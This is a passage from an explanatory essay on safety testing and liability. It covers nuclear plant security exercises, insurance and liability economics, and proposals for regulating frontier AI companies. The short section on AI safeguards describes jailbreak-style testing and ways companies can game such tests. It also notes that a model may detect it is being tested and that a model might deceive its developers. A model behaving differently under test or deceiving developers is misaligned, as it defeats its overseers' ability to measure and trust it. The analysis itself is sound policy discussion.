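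Many plants strengthened their defences for the test. GAO reviewed all 80 reports from the first decade:

| Defences used in the test | Plants | Plants that lost at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than normal | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| As in the security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |

Some of the 45 may have been better run, so the extra preparation may not explain the whole difference. But an NRC official told GAO that the reports omitted many cases, and that 52 of the first 55 tests used more guards than the security plan required, on average 80% more. So some of the 35 plants in the second row probably used extra guards too, and might have done even worse without them.

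A plant could send home the extra guards it had added for a test once the test was over. The NRC could hold the plant only to its security plan, which didn't include them. The Department of Energy had a better rule for its own sites. They had to write any improvement they made for a test into their security plans, so they were obliged to keep the defences that the test had shown to work, and inspectors returned to check.

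The NRC banned extra defences in November 2000 and redesigned the programme after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Plants then had an exercise every three years instead of about every eight. NRC material from 2004 describes a specially trained attacking force, kept separate from the plant's guards. Until then, plants had often used their own off-duty guards as attackers, and those guards might have wanted the defenders to win.

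In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises at power stations and a fuel plant. It judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. Even if those 33 were a random sample, two failures would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 20%. The result isn't comparable with the 1990s figures, which count plants that lost at least once in a series of exercises against a different assumed threat.

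The exercises also cannot show how often attacks will happen or whether real attackers will resemble the mock ones. For that, the NRC relies on another document, the "design basis threat", which sets out the attackers' numbers, training, weapons and tactics. A plant that can defeat five attackers may lose to ten, so the easiest way to improve every plant's results is to assume a weaker attack. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* found that the NRC's way of consulting the industry made it look as if the agency had changed the threat to suit what companies thought they could feasibly defend against.

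The NRC is now giving the plants more control. In April 2026 its commissioners decided that plants should help design the mock attacks, and that after 2028 the agency should only observe a single exercise conducted by the plant (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The industry's trade association had asked the agency to stop leading the exercises altogether.

Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said plants know their buildings best and can make the mock attacks more realistic, and that the NRC would still choose the target. The agency is also dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", which he thought made both sides focus on winning instead of learning. That argument has some merit, because a plant with less to lose from a bad result has less reason to cheat.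 But from 2018 to 2025 every ineffective exercise led only to a finding of the lowest severity, so the penalty was already small. Without the labels, outsiders will also find it harder to see whether security is getting worse.

NRC staff had told the commissioners that the exercises still revealed weaknesses that security plans and other documents didn't show. They also listed three protections against conflicts of interest: independent attackers, standard laser equipment and attack plans written by the agency. None of these applies when the NRC observes a plant's own exercise. The plant will therefore have some of the same opportunities the contractor had at Y-12, although an NRC inspector will be watching.

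### Attacking an AI company's safeguards

Outsiders can similarly test how hard AI safeguards are to get past by trying to make a model give help it should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. If testers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, the rule of three puts the chance of success at no more than about 1% per attempt. At 1%, someone who made 100 attempts would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a skilled attacker learns from each refusal.

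The company can influence the result by choosing the testers, limiting their time or giving them a version with stricter filters than customers get. It can also block only the exact wording that worked for the testers. If the test concerns how the model behaves, the model may detect that it is being tested. An anonymous tester with an ordinary customer account would avoid some of these problems.

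A good result also has to apply outside the test. Testers may find that a filter blocks every dangerous request, but that doesn't show whether the company has switched it on everywhere. Anthropic had failed to do this with its biological-weapons filters. A company therefore needs a record of where each safeguard is running, and someone has to check that record against the systems themselves.

Even a perfect measurement of the filter would not be enough to calculate the risk, which also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model and how likely they are to build a working weapon with its help. If experts' estimates of that likelihood range from one in 1,000 to one in a million, their estimates of the total risk will differ by a factor of 1,000, however many times the testers attack the filter.

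## Liability and insurance

The law can also make a company pay for the harm it causes. A court adds up the damage after an accident, so nobody has to estimate the risk in advance. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. This works like an outcome-based rule that puts a price on bad results and leaves the precautions to the company.

Suppose the diesel depot again has a 2% yearly chance of a £500,000 spill, which costs its owner £10,000 a year on average. A better valve would halve the chance and save him £5,000 a year. He will fit the valve if it costs £4,000 a year and leave it out if it costs £6,000. In each case, his choice also minimises the combined cost to him and his neighbours. His safety file makes no difference, because he pays for a spill whatever the file contains.

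### When the harm is bigger than the company

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that liability has the advantage where companies understand their risks better than officials do, and that regulation has it where a company couldn't pay for the harm in full or its victims might not sue. For instance, a patient may be unable to prove that radiation caused their cancer, because it looks like any other cancer.

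Liability creates no administrative costs for the courts until somebody sues, but lawsuits can be slow and expensive. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million, including $29 million for expenses rather than compensation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Congress in 2021. The last of the litigation ended in 2003, according to the commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

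For catastrophes, the most serious problem with liability is probably that companies can't pay for all the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Take a company worth $10 billion whose product has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm. The average harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's average loss is only $10 million. A precaution that halved the chance would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year but save the company only $5 million, so the company would not spend $6 million a year on it. A company worth $500 billion would spend up to $250 million a year, which is still only half of the harm prevented.

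The same limit affects whether the company sells the product at all. If it expects a profit of $50 million a year, it will go ahead, even though the average harm is 20 times as large.

Shavell considers several remedies. Lawmakers could require companies to have a minimum level of assets, though this would exclude some that could pay for the average harm but not the worst case. They could also hold a parent company liable, which helps if the parent has money and controls its subsidiary's actions. The threat of prison may deter managers whatever their company is worth, but criminal punishment is costly to impose. Lawmakers could also regulate safety directly, if they know what to require. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

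### Negligence gives the file its value back

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under this test, the depot would be negligent to leave out the valve at £4,000 but not at £6,000. ALARP is stricter and could require the valve at £6,000 too.

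Shavell showed that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. Under strict liability, halving the risk of the trillion-dollar accident saves the $10 billion company $5 million a year. Under negligence, the same precaution saves $10 million a year if a court would accept it as reasonable care, because the company would no longer be liable. The difference is larger for small improvements. A measure that reduced the risk by 1% would save $100,000 a year under strict liability, but it would still save $10 million under negligence if it was enough to meet the standard.

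But the court has to work out how careful the company was, possibly years later, and it will rely partly on documents. Suppose a file costing £3,000 a year would persuade a court that the depot had taken reasonable care without the new valve. The owner then avoids the same £10,000 liability for £1,000 less than the valve would cost, but a spill is as likely as before. A court is probably better able to expose such a file than most auditors are, since opposing lawyers can question the people who wrote it and hire an engineer to examine the tank. But they do this only if there is a spill and somebody sues.

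Negligence also leaves some harm uncompensated, even when courts apply it perfectly. Weil argues in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that the Hand test leads to too much risky activity, because a careful company doesn't pay for the risk that remains. With the new valve, the depot still has a 1% chance of a spill, which costs its neighbours £5,000 a year on average. An owner who could earn £4,000 a year from a second depot like it would open one under negligence, but not under strict liability.

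### How American nuclear insurance works

The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 was meant to guarantee money for the victims of a nuclear accident and to encourage companies to build reactors. It combines strict liability for serious accidents with a limit on the total that the industry has to pay. That total comes from several layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for each site | Private insurers | $500 million |
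| Charge after a larger accident | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge if a court finds that this may not be enough | The same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything above that | Congress decides | No set amount |

The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $200 billion in damage, about 12 times what these layers would provide. If an American company with one reactor caused an accident on that scale, its share of the industry charges would be about $166 million, less than 0.1% of the damage. Every other owner would pay the same amount per reactor.

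The company would also lose its reactor, which may worry it more. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers paid in claims and legal costs. Since then, the regulator has required owners to insure against much of the cost of cleanup, with at least $1.06 billion of cover for each site.

Site insurance rewards safety to some extent. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) reports that insurers could cut a plant's premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%, depending on its safety performance. The insurers considered radiation exposure, the plant's regulatory record, significant events and the condition of the containment, the structure meant to hold radiation in. An engineer at American Nuclear Insurers, the only group that sells this cover, said in WTW's *The Atomic Effect* (2026) that a site's engineering rating can still affect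 what it pays.

These differences in premium are small. The average site paid about $1.5 million in 2025. If the old range still applies and $1.5 million is the standard rate, the best site would pay $1.2 million and the worst $1.95 million. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day, so it would lose more from a one-day shutdown than the $750,000 a year between the highest and lowest premiums. Dubin and Rothwell also note that owners could usually pass their premiums on to customers, like the utilities that overpaid for coal.

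Insurers put about three quarters of each premium into a reserve and return part of it ten years later. The size of the refund depends on claims across the whole industry, so carelessness at one site does little to reduce that site's refund.

The charge reactors face after a larger accident doesn't depend on how safe they are. A Senate bill in the mid-1980s would have let the regulator reduce it for less hazardous reactors, but the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that all large reactors still face the same charge. After Three Mile Island, the regulator had ordered plants to install new emergency systems but set no general deadline. Dubin and Rothwell modeled how a discount would affect the time plants took to install them. With a maximum charge of $65 million, an average plant would wait 3.58 years, or 1.65 years if installing the systems reduced its charge by 30%. With the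 $5 million charge then in force, the discount would have shortened the wait by about two months.

The model assumes that customers don't end up paying the charge, and nobody has tested its prediction on real plants. But it suggests that a discount would matter more now that the charge is $158 million.

An insurance premium might look like an independent estimate of the risk. Dubin and Rothwell worked backwards from the average premium of their time, $800,000, assuming that 60% went on administration and that a serious accident would cost the insurers $35 million:

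yearly chance of an accident = (40% × $800,000) ÷ $35 million ≈ 0.9%

That was at least 30 times the regulator's own estimate. Either the insurers thought reactors were much more dangerous than the regulator did, or their insurance was very expensive to run. Insurers had no more meltdowns to learn from than anyone else, so we can't tell from their premium which estimate was closer.

### Do insurers check the plant or the paperwork?

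An insurer pays if its customer has an accident, so it has a better reason to look for danger than an auditor who depends on the customer's fees. Shavell's analysis shows that this incentive helps only if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. If it can't, and the law requires full insurance, the customer pays the same premium however it behaves and has no financial reason to take care. His example is a utility worth $200 million with a $1 billion policy. The utility may stop paying for extra staff training because its insurer wouldn't notice, whereas the insurer could more easily check whether a safety device is installed.

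According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*, the insurer's engineers inspect sites to gather information for setting premiums and to recommend ways of reducing losses. These inspections are in addition to those by the regulator and the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

Its engineer told WTW that inspections are meant to make claims less likely and to make sure the insurer can defend itself against any that arise. Records of workers' radiation doses are useful for both. Managers can use them to find where doses are too high, and the records can also help to defeat a worker's lawsuit years later, even if they never reduced anyone's dose. Reviewing a site with a history of contamination can take months, because the policy doesn't cover old pollution and the insurer needs enough data to tell it apart from anything new. Insurers therefore create paperwork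 of their own, and some of it, like this review, protects the insurer from paying for someone else's pollution without making the new reactor safer.

The insurer also has no financial reason to pay for safety measures that would only reduce harm above the policy limit. If the limit is $500 million, it loses $500 million whether an accident does $500 million of harm or $200 billion.

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, writes that insurers covering hacking failed for decades to make their customers more secure, partly because the data they needed were confidential and soon out of date. In the past several years they have succeeded, mainly by enforcing long-standing practices such as installing software updates promptly and requiring more than a password to log in. Thomas gives no figures for the improvement, but the account fits Shavell's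 reasoning, because these practices, like a valve, are easier for an insurer to check than staff training. An insurer can test whether a password alone opens an account, and it learns much more from that test than from a form on which the customer ticks "yes".

Insurers' safety requirements work where experts already know which precautions help. With frontier AI, an insurer could require a company to protect its models from theft, but it would have much more trouble judging whether a new model might deceive its developers.

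### Proposals for AI companies

Liability may work reasonably well for ordinary AI mistakes, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, because the companies involved can afford to pay. Even so, a developer that supplies several competing businesses may underinvest in safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit, according to the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026).

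Four recent proposals address harms that are too large or too rare for ordinary liability. In April 2026, Thomas described one of them, private verification, as a pending California bill and the other three as proposals.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a catastrophe costs more than the responsible company can pay, the other frontier companies should cover the rest. Suppose there are ten companies worth $10 billion each, and one has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Together they could pay $100 billion, so halving that risk would be worth $50 million a year to the group, compared with $5 million to the company if it were liable alone. The group's benefit is still only a tenth of the public's, but sharing liability gives rivals a reason to watch one another. US law already makes nuclear reactor owners share liability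 in a similar way, although with equal charges and a low limit.

Whether this scheme rewards lower risk depends on how it divides the cost among companies. Friedman suggests basing each company's share on a formula that could include computing power, the number of parameters in its models (the values that training adjusts) and its revenue from AI. These are easy to measure but mostly reflect size, so a company that doubled its spending on safeguards would owe the same amount. Friedman expects companies to form insurance pools that offer better cover to those meeting higher safety standards, which could bring back certificates.

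A company might also take more risks if its rivals will pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the company spend all its own money first, though he thinks it could sometimes be better to keep the company in business, for instance if it is close to a safety breakthrough. The scheme also has no effect unless courts find companies liable.

**Damages for near misses.** Weil has also proposed that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe. The company then pays for the danger while it still has money. Suppose the $10 billion company has one such accident a year on average, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of turning into the $1 trillion disaster. A court could add

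0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

to the damages each time. Halving the number of accidents would then save the company $500 million a year, the same as the harm it would prevent.

Of the four proposals, this one rewards lower risk most directly, but the court would have to estimate the probability, given here as one in 1,000. If it accepted an estimate of one in a million from the company's expert, the extra damages would fall to $1 million. Thomas adds that the law would have to define a near miss for a technology that changes faster than statutes or court decisions. The prospect of paying $1 billion would also give the company a reason to hide an accident that nobody outside had noticed.

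Thomas wants Congress to establish supervised self-regulation. Frontier companies would have to join an industry body that writes binding rules, and a government agency could change or reject those rules. The model is FINRA, which regulates more than 3,000 American securities firms under a federal agency's supervision. The AI version could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes every major frontier company except xAI. Minor changes, such as updated tests, could take effect immediately, but the agency could suspend them later.

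The main attraction is that all companies would face the same rules, so a company that delayed a model to test it wouldn't lose customers to a rival that skipped the test. But the body might have only about a dozen members, each with a seat on the board, and they could easily agree on lax rules. Thomas would add independent directors and whistleblower protections.

Some of the suggested rules would reward lower risk, or at least good test results. A model that scored too high on a test of biological danger would need further tests, and the body could block its release. Other rules would reward activity, such as Thomas's suggestion that companies might have to spend a minimum share of their revenue on safety. At 5%, a company with $20 billion in revenue would have to classify $1 billion of its spending as safety. American health insurers raised their spending under a similar rule, and an AI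 company could probably relabel its costs more easily.

California's SB 813 would create a commission to license "independent verification organizations", which could grant liability benefits to the AI companies they verify. A company would earn these benefits by obtaining a certificate. If a certificate removed all of the $10 billion company's liability, it would be worth up to $10 million a year, and once certified, the company would save nothing in damages by reducing the risk further. A smaller benefit, or a certificate that expired after a serious accident, would preserve more of the incentive to reduce risk.

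Much would also depend on who chooses the verifier. If companies can shop around, lenient verifiers will attract more customers, as they did in Gujarat. One version of the idea, known as private governance, tries to prevent this by ending legal protection for all of a verifying body's members if one member's safety failure causes the body to lose its licence. This gives companies a reason to choose a strict body, but it also gives the government a reason not to withdraw the licence of a body that covers most of the industry.

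In another version, called regulatory markets, the government sets the results that models must achieve, and a company needs a licensed auditor's approval to release a model. Thomas objects that officials would have to duplicate the auditors' work by running their own tests to check it. But random back-checks like Gujarat's would duplicate only a small part of that work.
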